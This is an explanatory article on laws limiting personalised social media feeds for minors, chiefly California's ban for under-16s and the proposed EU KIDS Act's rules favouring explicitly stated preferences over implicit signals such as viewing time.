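The package California passed in September gives under-16s no choice of feed. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this with the Australian and European approaches, which depend on people using an option. A ban covers teenagers who would never change a setting, but it may also rule out feeds based on teenagers' own survey answers.

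The KIDS Act would allow such feeds. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the Act mainly as a limit on account creation by children under 15, but the Act also covers how recommender systems work. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rankings for minors would have to give "primary weight" to preferences users state explicitly. Platforms would have to switch off recommendations based on implicit signals, such as viewing time, by default. They could not use data from outside the service, and would have to measure quality, safety and mental health as well as use.

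EU guidelines from July 2025 already recommend some of these measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened the Better Feeds group, called the guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals from explicit ones. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Act would make parts of the guidelines binding.

This would remove the signal that fills a girl's feed with dieting videos when she pauses on them because she worries about her weight. It would help less if she asked for the videos, as some people with eating disorders do. The proposal partly covers that case, because it would bar suggestions that put a minor at risk, including through repetition. Platforms would then have to recognise such videos, which Meta's screening tools largely failed to do.

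The Act could also change adults' feeds. Galissaire notes that its design rules would apply to every user unless the platform has established that the person is over 18. An adult who doesn't want to prove her age would get the ranking meant for minors. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit on accounts would apply to every large platform, because each has at least one of the several features that would trigger it, which include profiling-based recommendations.

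The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the text. The Parliament has already asked for stricter rules in some respects. In *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, its members call for a minimum age of 16 and a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors, who would then be unable to switch them back on.
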